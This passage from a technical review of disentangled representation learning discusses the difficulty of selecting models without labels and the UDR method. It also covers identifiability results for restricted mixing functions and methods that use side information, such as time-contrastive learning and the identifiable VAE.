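Averaging over six scores makes sense only if they measure roughly the same thing. In the 2019 study, all the scores except Modularity ranked models similarly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but they agreed less on the other data sets. The choice of score can also change how much the objective appears to matter. On Cars3D, the objective explains 1% of the variance in the BetaVAE score but 36% of the variance in DCI disentanglement.

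The extended study compares two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when a user changes one coordinate at a time and inspects the resulting images. The first has the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement score, 0.94 to 0.77.

Locatello and colleagues trace such conflicts to two sources. First, some scores measure different properties. MIG and the SAP score compare coordinates for a given factor, so they measure completeness and do not penalise a coordinate that mixes several factors, whereas DCI disentanglement does. Second, the scores use different methods to estimate how strongly each coordinate depends on each factor. The ranking of models changed with the estimation method even when they applied the same final formula. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally with two kinds of estimate.

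Computing the scores a second time with 10,000 labelled examples gave nearly the same ranking of models, so random error in the scores explains little of the variation between seeds. With 100 examples, the rankings were noticeably less stable.

### Choosing among trained models

The study's results on model selection matter more in practice than its variance figures. If users could recognise the good runs, variation between seeds would be a minor inconvenience, because they could train 50 models and keep the best one.

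Locatello and colleagues tested ways to choose a model for data without labels. They first looked for a rule of thumb, such as a penalty strength that usually works, and found none that held across data sets. They then checked whether disentanglement scores could be predicted from quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler term, the full training objective and the total correlation. Some of these quantities correlated with the scores, but not in a consistent pattern.

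The third approach was to find good settings on a labelled data set and use them on another. To test it, the researchers picked a data set, a score and a seed at random, and selected the objective and strength that scored highest. They then compared this setting, under a different seed, with a randomly chosen model. They repeated the test 10,000 times and counted how often the selected setting did at least as well.

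| Where the comparison took place | 2019 study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Random choice would succeed about 50% of the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. The top row applies only when the user has labels for the data set of interest, and even then the selected setting does worse than a random model about one time in five, because a good setting can still get a bad seed. Someone with unlabelled data can at best match the third row, where careful selection on another data set is only modestly better than chance. If the selection score also differs from the property the user needs, the advantage nearly disappears.

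The reliance on toy images is less of a problem for the finding about model selection than for the variance figures. These objectives are best suited to simple scenes with independent factors, so there is little reason to expect selection to become easier on more complicated images.

Researchers still work around this problem. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) tunes its models using true factor values where available, and calls this "oracle validation". This allows it to compare what the methods can achieve, but not what a user without labels would get. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and, for each family of models, reported the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper describes this as a best-case protocol and lists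 it as a limitation. Locatello and colleagues found reconstruction error, among other quantities, unreliable for selecting disentangled models.

Some applications have no agreed factors to score models against, so *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) tuned its models for recommendation quality. This criterion is clear but does not directly favour disentanglement.

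### Agreement between runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) made the best-known proposal for selecting models without labels in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They assume that runs which disentangle the data find the same factors, apart from order and sign, while entangled runs each mix the factors differently. If so, a model whose representation closely matches those of other runs is likely to be disentangled. The assumption relies on a theory of why VAE training favours particular axes. Duan and colleagues expect this theory to hold for most of these VAEs but not necessarily for other models.

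Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares models in pairs:

1. Discard the coordinates that carry almost no information about the image.
2. Measure the similarity between every remaining coordinate of one model and every remaining coordinate of the other, ignoring signs.
3. For each coordinate, square its highest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities to all the other model's coordinates.
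4. Average the results over the coordinates of both models.

A model's final score is the median over its comparisons with other runs. If two runs find the same two independent factors, each coordinate has one similarity of 1 and one of 0, so the result is 1. If one run is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, all four correlations are 0.71, and the result is 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35. (This example uses ordinary correlations. Duan and colleagues preferred a version based on regression weights, which worked slightly better.)

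They tested UDR on 5,400 models, including models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that use labels. This rose to 0.60 when they compared each model with runs at all penalty strengths instead of only its own. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR matched them almost as well as they matched each other. In one test, UDR's correlation with the BetaVAE score was still 0.51 with only five comparisons per model, against 0.61 with 45.

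Duan and colleagues also see an advantage in scoring models without labels. A scene's colours can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A score based on labels favours whichever description the labels use, while UDR allows any description on which the runs agree.

A high UDR score does not show that a model has found the factors that generated the data. If a method's inductive bias led every run to the same entangled solution, the runs would agree and UDR would rate them all highly.

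UDR cannot pick out a single disentangled model in a group of entangled ones, because no other model in the group has a similar representation. When it compares only runs with the same penalty strength, each model's score is drawn towards the group average, so UDR is better at choosing strengths than seeds. It also doesn't penalise a model for missing factors, and models that learn only some of them often score higher. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues suggest using UDR to find stable settings but still describe unsupervised model selection as unsolved.

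*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies UDR beyond images, using five seeds per setting to choose a learning rate and a sparsity level, but notes that selection without labels remains "notoriously difficult".

### Whether disentanglement helps with later tasks

Researchers want disentangled representations partly because they should make later learning easier. If one coordinate holds an object's size, a classifier should need only a few labelled examples to learn to predict size. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate predictions on the dSprites data sets and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the relationship was weak or absent on others, such as Cars3D. Some scores may also partly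 measure how much information a representation contains, which would produce such a correlation even if disentanglement itself did not help.

A more direct measure of the need for labels is the accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, though there were exceptions, notably for MIG and DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D when the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees. The ratio is imperfect because a representation that performs badly with any number of labels also gets a value near 1. Some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites had high ratios for this reason.

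Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that predicting single factors is a very simple task. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) got a different result with a harder task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, which used puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. In every row, one to three factors, such as shape or colour, stay constant, and the solver must choose which of six images completes the pattern.

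Van Steenkiste et al. (2019) trained 360 VAEs on modified dSprites images and on Shapes3D, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each VAE's representation, 3,600 in all. Early in training, networks with more disentangled representations were more accurate. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores predicted accuracy best, and MIG and the SAP score only weakly. Reconstruction error predicted accuracy much less well than the FactorVAE score at this stage, which suggests that how the information was arranged mattered, not just how much of it there was.

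After 100,000 training steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. With enough training, a network can apparently learn to use an entangled representation, but it can't recover information the representation lacks. Disentanglement helped for about the first 20,000 steps of 32 puzzles each, or 640,000 puzzles. The study therefore supports a benefit when training data is limited relative to the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't show that a few hundred examples would be enough.

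*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on Shapes3D with models trained on pairs of related images. The puzzle solver did better with models that had a lower training reconstruction loss, but again only when it had seen relatively few puzzles.

Duan and colleagues found that UDR scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers built on the representations, compared with an average of 0.72 for scores that use labels. UDR scores also had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned a clustering task. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the highest-scoring representation than with the lowest-scoring one.

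In 2019, Locatello and colleagues knew of no earlier work that convincingly showed disentangled representations to be useful. These results changed their view, and in the extended version of their paper they called the evidence from abstract reasoning and fairness compelling, though only for some kinds of disentanglement. But all of these findings are correlations across trained models, so other differences between the representations could explain part of the benefit. The selection problem also remains, because most of the scores that predict usefulness still require knowing the true factors.

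## Restricting how factors produce observations

The impossibility argument assumes a learner that allows any mixing function, so it does not apply to linear ICA, which allows only linear ones. But rendering an image is not linear, because when a white square crosses a black background, the pixels in its path turn white and then black again. Researchers have therefore looked for families of nonlinear functions that could include f but exclude its entangled alternative f∘m⁻¹.

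Most of these families restrict the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Column i, written ∂f/∂z_i, gives the rate at which each pixel changes as factor i increases with the other factors fixed. For the horizontal position of a white square, the column is positive along the right edge, where pixels are turning white, negative along the left edge, and zero elsewhere. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of the columns, and an off-diagonal entry is zero exactly when the two corresponding columns are perpendicular.

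### Four families of mixing functions

| Family | Condition at every z | Equations for three factors | Result for independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | JᵀJ = I | 6 | Identifiable |
| Conformal maps | JᵀJ = λ(z)² I | 5 | Identifiable |
| Maps with orthogonal columns | JᵀJ is diagonal | 3 | Locally identifiable |
| Volume-preserving maps | det(JᵀJ) = 1 | 1 | Not identifiable, even locally |

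The first result comes from *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* by Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), and Buchholz and colleagues proved the other three. As in linear ICA, the "identifiable" results assume that at most one factor is Gaussian.

A local isometry preserves distances between nearby points. If two local isometries, f and f′, produce the same images, then the map f′⁻¹∘f between their factors is also a local isometry. Such a map from a space to itself keeps straight lines straight, so it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. This leaves only the linear problem, which can be solved if the factors are non-Gaussian.

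Conformal maps may also stretch or shrink the space by an amount that varies from place to place, provided it is the same in every direction, so they preserve angles. For three or more factors, a nineteenth-century theorem of Liouville shows that the only conformal maps from a space to itself are shifts, rotations, uniform rescalings, and combinations of these with an inversion, which sends x to x/|x|². Since f′⁻¹∘f must be one of these, Buchholz and colleagues could use the factors' independence to show that it can only reorder the factors, flip their signs, shift them and rescale them all by the same amount. Conformal maps of the plane are far more varied, so for two factors their theorem also requires each factor to have a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive limits.

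Maps with orthogonal columns can stretch each factor by a different amount, as long as the factors' effects remain perpendicular. This family is much larger, and the result for it is weaker. If f is fully known at the start and then changes smoothly, the distribution of images determines every change, provided that the columns stay orthogonal and the behaviour of f near the edge of the factors' range remains known. The result does not exclude a false solution that no gradual change can reach, although Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable.

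Requiring f, the function that produces observations from factors, to preserve volume does not help identify the factors. Suppose the factors are uniformly distributed. Their density is constant, so a map of the factors preserves their distribution exactly when it preserves volume. Any map m that mixes the factors but preserves their distribution therefore preserves volume. If f does too, so does the alternative f∘m⁻¹, and the restriction rules out none of these alternatives.

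Requiring the map to preserve volume also fails to identify the factors locally. For two uniform factors on the unit square, one can rotate each thin ring of a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on the ring's radius and falls to zero at the rim. This mixes the factors without changing any area or moving anything outside the disc, and the rotation can grow smoothly from zero. For non-uniform factors, a false map must preserve both volume and density, which it can do by moving points along surfaces of constant density. Buchholz and colleagues compare volume-preserving maps to incompressible fluids, which can be stirred, in contrast to rigid solids, which can only turn and shift.

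### Independent mechanism analysis

Orthogonal columns have attracted the most interest, partly because of a causal argument. Gresele and colleagues apply the principle of independent causal mechanisms to each speaker's influence on a recording made in a room. They assume that where one person stands is not tuned to where the others stand or where the microphones are. They call this approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

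IMA turns this idea into mathematics by requiring the directions of the factors' effects to be exactly perpendicular. This requirement approximates what would happen if each direction were drawn independently and uniformly at random. Two such directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.009 for an image with 12,288 pixel values, so they would be almost perpendicular.

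For images, this number overstates the argument's strength, because real factors do not act in random directions. For example, brightening a white square and enlarging it both lighten the pixels along its edges. Suppose the square is 16 pixels wide and its edges run through the middle of pixels, so the edge pixels are half as bright as the interior. Brightening then changes the edge pixels half as much as the interior, while enlarging changes only the edge pixels. The cosine between the two effects is about 0.25, an angle of 76 degrees.

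The result also depends on how we describe the scene. If position means the square's centre, position and size have perpendicular effects, because growth lightens the left and right edges equally, while movement lightens one and darkens the other. If position means the left edge, the effects are not perpendicular, because growth happens only on the right, where movement also lightens pixels. Both descriptions generate the same images, and a programmer could reasonably use either.

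Gresele and colleagues measure violations with a penalty, which for a square Jacobian is

c(z) = Σ log ‖∂f/∂z_i‖ − log |det J|.

The penalty compares the volume of a rectangular box, whose sides are as long as the columns, with the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The volumes are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. For two columns at an angle θ, the penalty is −log sin θ, which is 0.35 at 45 degrees.

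The false factors of the impossibility theorem usually incur this penalty. In the earlier example with two uniform factors and the matrix A, if the true f is an isometry, the columns of the rival f∘m⁻¹ are perpendicular only where the two coordinates of An have the same absolute value. When the rival's factors are (0.9, 0.5), its columns meet at about 103 degrees.

Gresele and colleagues proved that the Darmois construction always has a positive average penalty if the observed variables depend on each other. They proved the same for the rotation-based maps when f is conformal, with a few exceptions. They also generated 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two factors, and every Darmois solution they learned from these had a penalty well above zero. But they ruled out only these known kinds of false solution and did not prove identifiability.

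### What orthogonality cannot decide

The position of a ball on a field shows why orthogonality is not enough. In Cartesian coordinates (x, y), changing x moves the ball sideways and changing y moves it up or down. In polar coordinates (r, θ), changing r moves the ball toward or away from the centre and changing θ moves it around the centre. These movements are also perpendicular, so both descriptions meet the condition, even though each polar coordinate depends on both Cartesian ones.

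Assuming that the factors are independent can decide between Cartesian and polar coordinates. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent, but r and θ are not, because the ball can travel further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side. On a fan-shaped field with its tip cut off, only r and θ are independent. The assumption therefore selects different factors for the two fields, although the ball moves in the same way on both.

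If the ball's position follows a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions, independence does not identify the factors either. Then x and y are independent, but so are r and θ, and so are the coordinates along any rotated pair of x and y axes.

Linear ICA avoids this problem by allowing at most one Gaussian factor. Buchholz and colleagues point out that this is not enough for maps with orthogonal columns, because such maps can rescale each factor separately and nonlinearly. They can therefore turn two uniform factors into two Gaussian observations, and rotating those observations gives another map with orthogonal columns. A theorem for this family must exclude certain combinations of factor distributions and mixing functions, not just certain factor distributions.

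### A theorem that does not need independence

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved that orthogonal effects identify the factors if f is also invertible and analytic. An analytic function is determined everywhere by its derivatives at a single point.

Their first assumption is that the columns of J are perpendicular, so J = QD. Each column of Q has length 1 and gives the direction of one factor's effect, and the diagonal matrix D gives the strengths of these effects.

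Simon and colleagues also add a condition on joint variation, which compares two models f and g that explain the same images. The matrix R = Q_fᵀQ_g describes how one model's directions are turned relative to the other's. If, at some point, all derivatives of R with respect to each single factor are zero, then its mixed derivatives must be zero there too. A rotation through the angle z₁z₂ would break this rule at z = 0, since changing either factor alone leaves the angle at zero but changing both does not. They argue that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would belong to none of them.

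The second assumption is that every combination of factor values can occur. Formally, the factors have bounded ranges, and rescaling each axis separately turns the set of possible values into a full cube. The factors may still be correlated. For example, temperature falls with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. The assumption fails if one factor determines another.

Under these assumptions, the factors are identifiable up to a reordering and a separate invertible function of each one. The proof runs as follows:

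1. Let h be the map from the factors of g to the factors of f. Because both Jacobians have the form QD, the Jacobian of h is D_f⁻¹ R D_g, with R orthogonal.
2. After the axes are stretched, h maps the cube onto itself and is smooth right up to the boundary. It therefore takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. A movement within one face must remain a movement within the face it maps to, which forces some entries of R to be zero. Along an edge, where several faces meet, so many entries are zero that R can only reorder the axes and flip their signs. R varies smoothly and cannot jump from one such matrix to another, so it is constant along the edge.
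4. At each corner, one edge runs in the direction of each factor, so all the single-factor derivatives of R are zero there. The condition on joint variation makes the mixed derivatives zero as well. Since R is analytic, it is then constant throughout the cube.

As R only reorders the axes, each coordinate of h depends on a single factor.

This proof relies on the boundary of the factors' range, whereas the ball example relied on independence. On a rectangular field, the possible values of x and y fill a rectangle, but those of the polar coordinates do not. This is true even if the ball spends most of its time in one corner, as long as it can reach every part of the field.

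Much of the proof depends on the condition on joint variation, without which the argument would control R only along the edges of the cube. This condition is harder to interpret than orthogonality because it restricts pairs of models and so rules out some rival models by assumption. Simon and colleagues say that it amounts to a condition on each model individually, but they do not show which rendering processes satisfy it. Their proof leaves open whether the other assumptions would be enough without it.

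A companion theorem covers independent factors, of which at most one may be Gaussian, and allows unbounded ranges. It requires that as a factor approaches the end of its range, the observation does not diverge to infinity and the other factors' effect on it does not vanish. This rules out functions f that turn uniform factors into Gaussian observations. It also rules out linear mixing of unbounded factors, so the theorem does not include Comon's result as a special case, although Simon and colleagues describe it as a nonlinear generalisation of ICA.

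### Tests on artificial mixtures

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that compute the exact probability of each observation. The data came from three, six or nine factors, either independent or strongly dependent, combined by mixing functions that were either conformal or more general maps with orthogonal columns. For each setting, they trained 30 models with the IMA penalty and 30 without it, 720 in total.

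All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often nearly perfect and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones, though it was worse with nine factors. In the failed runs, training tended to get stuck in solutions where the learned factor space had folded over on itself. An extra penalty on points near the boundary helped prevent this, but it requires some knowledge of the factors' range.

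These experiments confirm that the penalty works when the data satisfy the assumptions, as they did here by construction. The penalty is not yet practical to apply directly to images because it requires computing the full Jacobian at every training step.

### Whether this overturns the impossibility result

Simon and colleagues write that their findings "challenge the prevailing impossibility claims for unsupervised disentanglement". The impossibility theorem still holds, because they drop its second premise, as Comon did. They go further than Comon because orthogonality allows strongly nonlinear mixing and dependent factors.

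Training is unsupervised in that it uses only observations, but someone must still decide that the process behind those observations has orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues answer that orthogonality is part of the definition of a meaningful factor, so there is nothing to verify in the data. Under this definition, the theorem shows that the data have at most one description that meets all the conditions, apart from order and scale. It does not show that such a description exists, or that it matches the variables that produced the data. For example, the programmer who records the square's left edge has used real factors that fail the definition.

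### Why VAEs favour orthogonal effects

Training an ordinary VAE already favours orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian, although the objective has no explicit term for this. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) argued this from an approximation to the objective, and *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) proved it for nonlinear decoders with little noise.

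The cause is that the encoder treats its coordinates as independent for each image, which gives q(z|x) a diagonal covariance. The gap between the VAE's objective and log p(x) is the divergence between q(z|x) and the decoder's true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of factor values that could have produced the image. When the decoder's noise has a small variance 1/γ², this posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance

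(JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ².

The covariance is diagonal only if the columns of J are perpendicular, so the encoder can match the posterior only in that case. Otherwise some gap remains however well the encoder is trained, and the smallest possible gap is the IMA penalty. As the noise shrinks, the VAE's objective therefore approaches log p(x) − c(z).

This explains how a VAE can learn particular axes despite its Gaussian prior. Suppose two factors have perpendicular effects of lengths 2 and 1. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves log p(x) unchanged, but the new effects meet at 127 degrees, which lowers the VAE's objective by 0.22 per image. If both effects had length 1, they would stay perpendicular after the rotation and the objective would not change. A VAE can thus separate two Gaussian factors of different strengths, which linear ICA cannot do. However, if the true effects are not perpendicular,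 the same penalty makes the VAE learn the wrong axes.

Reizinger and colleagues checked this on conformal mixtures of three factors. As they reduced the decoder's noise, the penalty fell and the MCC rose. When they added a linear map that made the true effects non-perpendicular, the MCC fell. On images of simple shapes with four factors, their best VAE's correlations with the true factors were 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position and colour, and 0.933 for size. They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which is ambiguous for symmetrical shapes. Their proof assumes a very flexible encoder and as many observed variables as factors, so it does not strictly cover images.

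Simon and colleagues removed the encoder's restriction by replacing the diagonal Gaussian in a β-VAE with a flexible distribution that can match a posterior of almost any shape. They trained ten models of each kind. The average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. If the independent prior were enough to disentangle the factors, a better approximation to the posterior should not have lowered the scores.

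The preference is still weak. Scores for the standard β-VAE on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, consistent with the large differences between seeds that Locatello and colleagues found. Reizinger and colleagues suspect that the factors in that study's data sets did not have orthogonal effects, but they did not test this.

### Sparse and diverse influence

Other theorems place conditions on the rows of the Jacobian instead of its columns. Row j lists how strongly each factor affects observed variable j. If many of these entries are zero, the pattern of zeros can make the factors identifiable.

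Suppose one microphone picks up only the first speaker, another only the second, and a third both. After any rotation that mixes the two speakers, at most one of the three recordings still depends on a single factor. A learner that selects the Jacobian with the most zeros would therefore separate the speakers, even if both voices were Gaussian. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, under a condition they call structural sparsity.

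Sparsity is plausible for scenes made of separate objects, because each pixel usually shows only one of them. It is less plausible for the properties of a single object. A pixel on the edge of the square depends on the square's brightness, size and position, and a background pixel may become part of the square when the square moves.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) replaces sparsity with a weaker requirement that allows every factor to affect every observed variable. Each row of J is a point in a space with one axis per factor. The points must lie inside a diamond-shaped region (a weighted L1 ball, which limits the weighted sum of a row's absolute entries) and spread out far enough to surround the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. A further condition limits where this ellipsoid may touch the shape that the points enclose. In practice, each factor must strongly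 raise some observed variables and strongly lower others, and the other factors must have little influence on those variables. This requires at least twice as many observed variables as factors.

Their method trains a model to reconstruct the data while maximizing the volume spanned by the columns of its Jacobian, with the absolute entries of each row adding up to no more than a fixed limit. An example with four observed variables and two factors shows why this discourages mixing. If the Jacobian's rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the limit is 1 per row, the squared volume det(JᵀJ) is 4. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives every row two entries of absolute size 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Shrinking the rows to meet the limit reduces the squared volume to 1, so maximizing the volume favors the unmixed factors.

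Nguyen and Fu require neither independence nor perpendicular effects, and they argue that their condition becomes easier to meet as the number of observed variables grows. But adding pixels does not always help. For example, brightening a white square does not darken any pixel at any resolution, so images of the square fail the condition as stated.

### Whether the conditions can be checked

Researchers cannot confirm any of these conditions from images alone. The flows with and without the IMA penalty fitted the data equally well, so the quality of the fit did not indicate which ones had recovered the factors.

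Images can in principle show that orthogonality is false, but only if there are at least four factors. Two or three factors can always be chosen to have perpendicular effects, at least over a small region. With four factors, there are six pairs of effects to make perpendicular and only four functions to choose, so most curved surfaces have no such description. If a flow with the penalty could not fit the data, that would count against orthogonality, but the folded solutions with nine factors show that training can also fail when orthogonality holds.

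Anyone who controls the rendering program can check orthogonality directly by changing one factor slightly at a time and measuring the angles between the resulting changes in the image. For photographs, this would require varying each factor separately, which only someone who already knows the factors can do. The assumption that all combinations of factor values occur holds in dSprites by design, but checking it for data collected in the world also requires knowing the factor values.

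Whether a process has orthogonal or sparse effects also depends partly on how the observations are recorded. Suppose the Jacobian from two speakers to two microphones has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Doubling the volume of the first microphone changes them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which meet at 53 degrees, although the speakers and the room are the same. A change of volume leaves any zeros in the Jacobian in place. Replacing the two recordings with their sum and difference can remove zeros, but with suitable scaling it preserves the angles between columns.

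No real process will meet the conditions exactly, so it matters how quickly the methods fail as the departures grow. In *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) mixed five factors with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. Networks with more layers had columns further from perpendicular. Up to about 10 to 12 layers, the true mixing function still had a lower penalty than the Darmois solution. Training with the penalty recovered the factors better than training without it, though the results overlapped beyond about ten layers. Two standard penalties on large network weights did not give the same benefit.

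These networks had orthogonal weight matrices, which favour the method. With the uniformly drawn weights used in earlier ICA experiments, the true and false solutions were harder to tell apart. Sliwa and colleagues also found that plain maximum-likelihood training moved steadily away from perpendicular columns, so a flow will not find such columns by default.

Only the most restrictive family has a theoretical guarantee for maps that approximately satisfy its constraint. If a map's Jacobian is close to a rotation at every point, the map is close to a single rotation. Buchholz and colleagues note that researchers would need similar bounds for the other families of mixing functions in ICA to justify training with penalties and to determine what a finite sample can recover.

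## Using time, labels or other side information

The impossibility argument assumes that the learner sees only independent samples of x. Real data often comes with more information, such as a video frame's time stamp and neighbouring frames, or a photograph's label or caption. Researchers call this side information, or an auxiliary variable, and write it u. If the distribution of the factors changes with u in enough different ways, the factors can be identifiable for almost any invertible function f.

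Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, both have variance 1 during the first hour of a recording, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the second hour. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. In the first hour the new factors are also independent. In the second hour each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A learner that requires independent factors in both hours can therefore reject the rotation, although data from the first hour alone could not rule it out. To escape rejection, false factors must be independent at every value of the side information u under the same mixing function, and each further value makes this harder.

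### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a proof of identifiability and a practical method. Time-contrastive learning has four steps:

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to name the segment from a single data point. The last hidden layer, h(x), has one unit per factor, and a final linear layer gives segment τ the score w_τ·h(x) + b_τ.
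4. Discard the final layer and apply linear ICA to h(x).

The segment numbers come with the data, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Predicting the segment is useful only because it forces the network to represent how the segments differ.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's scores reveal the densities of the data. If the segments are equally long, the score of segment τ relative to the first is log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x). Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the factors are independent within each segment and that the log-density of factor i is λ_τ,i q(z_i) minus a constant. The function q stays the same, and only the multiplier λ changes between segments. For a Gaussian factor with mean 0, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance. The log-density of an observation is then

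log p_τ(x) = Σ λ_τ,i q(z_i) + log |det J(x)| − log Z_τ,

where J is the Jacobian of f⁻¹ and Z_τ is a normalising constant. The Jacobian term depends on the unknown mixing function but not on the segment, so subtracting the first segment's log-density removes it:

w_τ·h(x) + b_τ = Σ (λ_τ,i − λ₁,i) q(z_i) + constant.

Each segment gives one such equation. We can solve the equations if the multipliers vary differently enough that the matrix of their differences has rank n, where n is the number of factors. Each q(z_i) is then a weighted sum of the outputs h(x), plus a constant. This requires at least n + 1 segments.

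Suppose the recording has a third hour, in which z₁ has variance 1 and z₂ has variance 4. The log-density in the second hour minus that in the first is 0.375z₁² − 0.69, and the log-density in the third hour minus that in the first is 0.375z₂² − 0.69. An ideal classifier of the hour therefore has to compute z₁² and z₂², no matter how the factors produce the observations.

In real data, several factors usually change at once, and the hidden layer may hold any linear mixture of the squares. Linear ICA can separate the squares because they are not Gaussian. Squaring also loses the factors' signs. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered, because the points with z_i = 0 divide the space of observations in two, but they warn that this step may be very difficult to implement.

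In tests, the method did reasonably well at recovering 20 artificial factors mixed by neural networks, while a kernel-based nonlinear ICA method and a denoising autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network.

They also trained the network on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers, cut into segments of 12.5 seconds. In other sessions the volunteers heard sounds, saw images or felt touches. A simple classifier identified the type of stimulus more accurately from the network's features than from the other methods' features. The features were therefore useful, but the true factors of brain activity are unknown, so this result cannot show that the method found them.

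The theory needs accurate log-densities, but a classifier can predict the right segment without them. Khemakhem and colleagues generated data in which a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified these data accurately but left the factors mixed.

### From segments to general side information

Segments help only if the factors' distributions change over time. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) covers series whose distribution stays constant but whose current values depend on earlier ones. Its method, permutation-contrastive learning, trains a classifier to tell real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs whose second member comes from a random time. An earlier method required each factor to have a different pattern of correlation over time. Permutation-contrastive learning works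 even if all factors behave alike, provided their dependence on the past is not Gaussian. For Gaussian factors, it removes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) brought both methods into one framework. The auxiliary variable u can be the time, the previous observation, the position of an image patch, a soundtrack, a class label or an experimental condition. A classifier learns to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled, and its score must be a sum of terms, each depending on u and one output h_i(x). If the factors are independent given u, and u affects them in diverse enough ways, each output is an invertible function of a single factor.

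For n factors, the first and second derivatives of each factor's log-density given u form a list of 2n numbers. "Diverse enough" means that at every point there are 2n + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first value's list from each of the others leaves 2n linearly independent vectors.

The factors must be independent given u, which rules out many choices of u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner warn against computing u from the observation. For example, if u is z₁ + z₂, each factor determines the other once u is known. Labels that people assign after looking at an image can cause a similar problem. If annotators call a square "prominent" when it is large or bright, the small squares among the prominent ones will tend to be bright, even if size and brightness are independent overall.

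### The identifiable VAE

The contrastive methods recover factors but do not give a model that can generate new data. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore built side information into a VAE, which they call the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. An observation is x = f(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z, and there can be more observed variables than factors. The main change from the ordinary VAE is that the prior depends on u:

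p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)), with j running from 1 to k.

Given u, the factors are independent, and each follows a distribution from an exponential family. The k functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, are the aspects of factor i that u can influence, and λᵢⱼ(u) controls how strongly. Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian factor whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). In practice, a neural network computes λ(u), the encoder takes both x and u as input, and training maximises the usual lower bound.

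Theorem 1 has four conditions:

1. The Fourier transform of the noise density is zero at most on a set of volume zero. Gaussian noise meets this condition.
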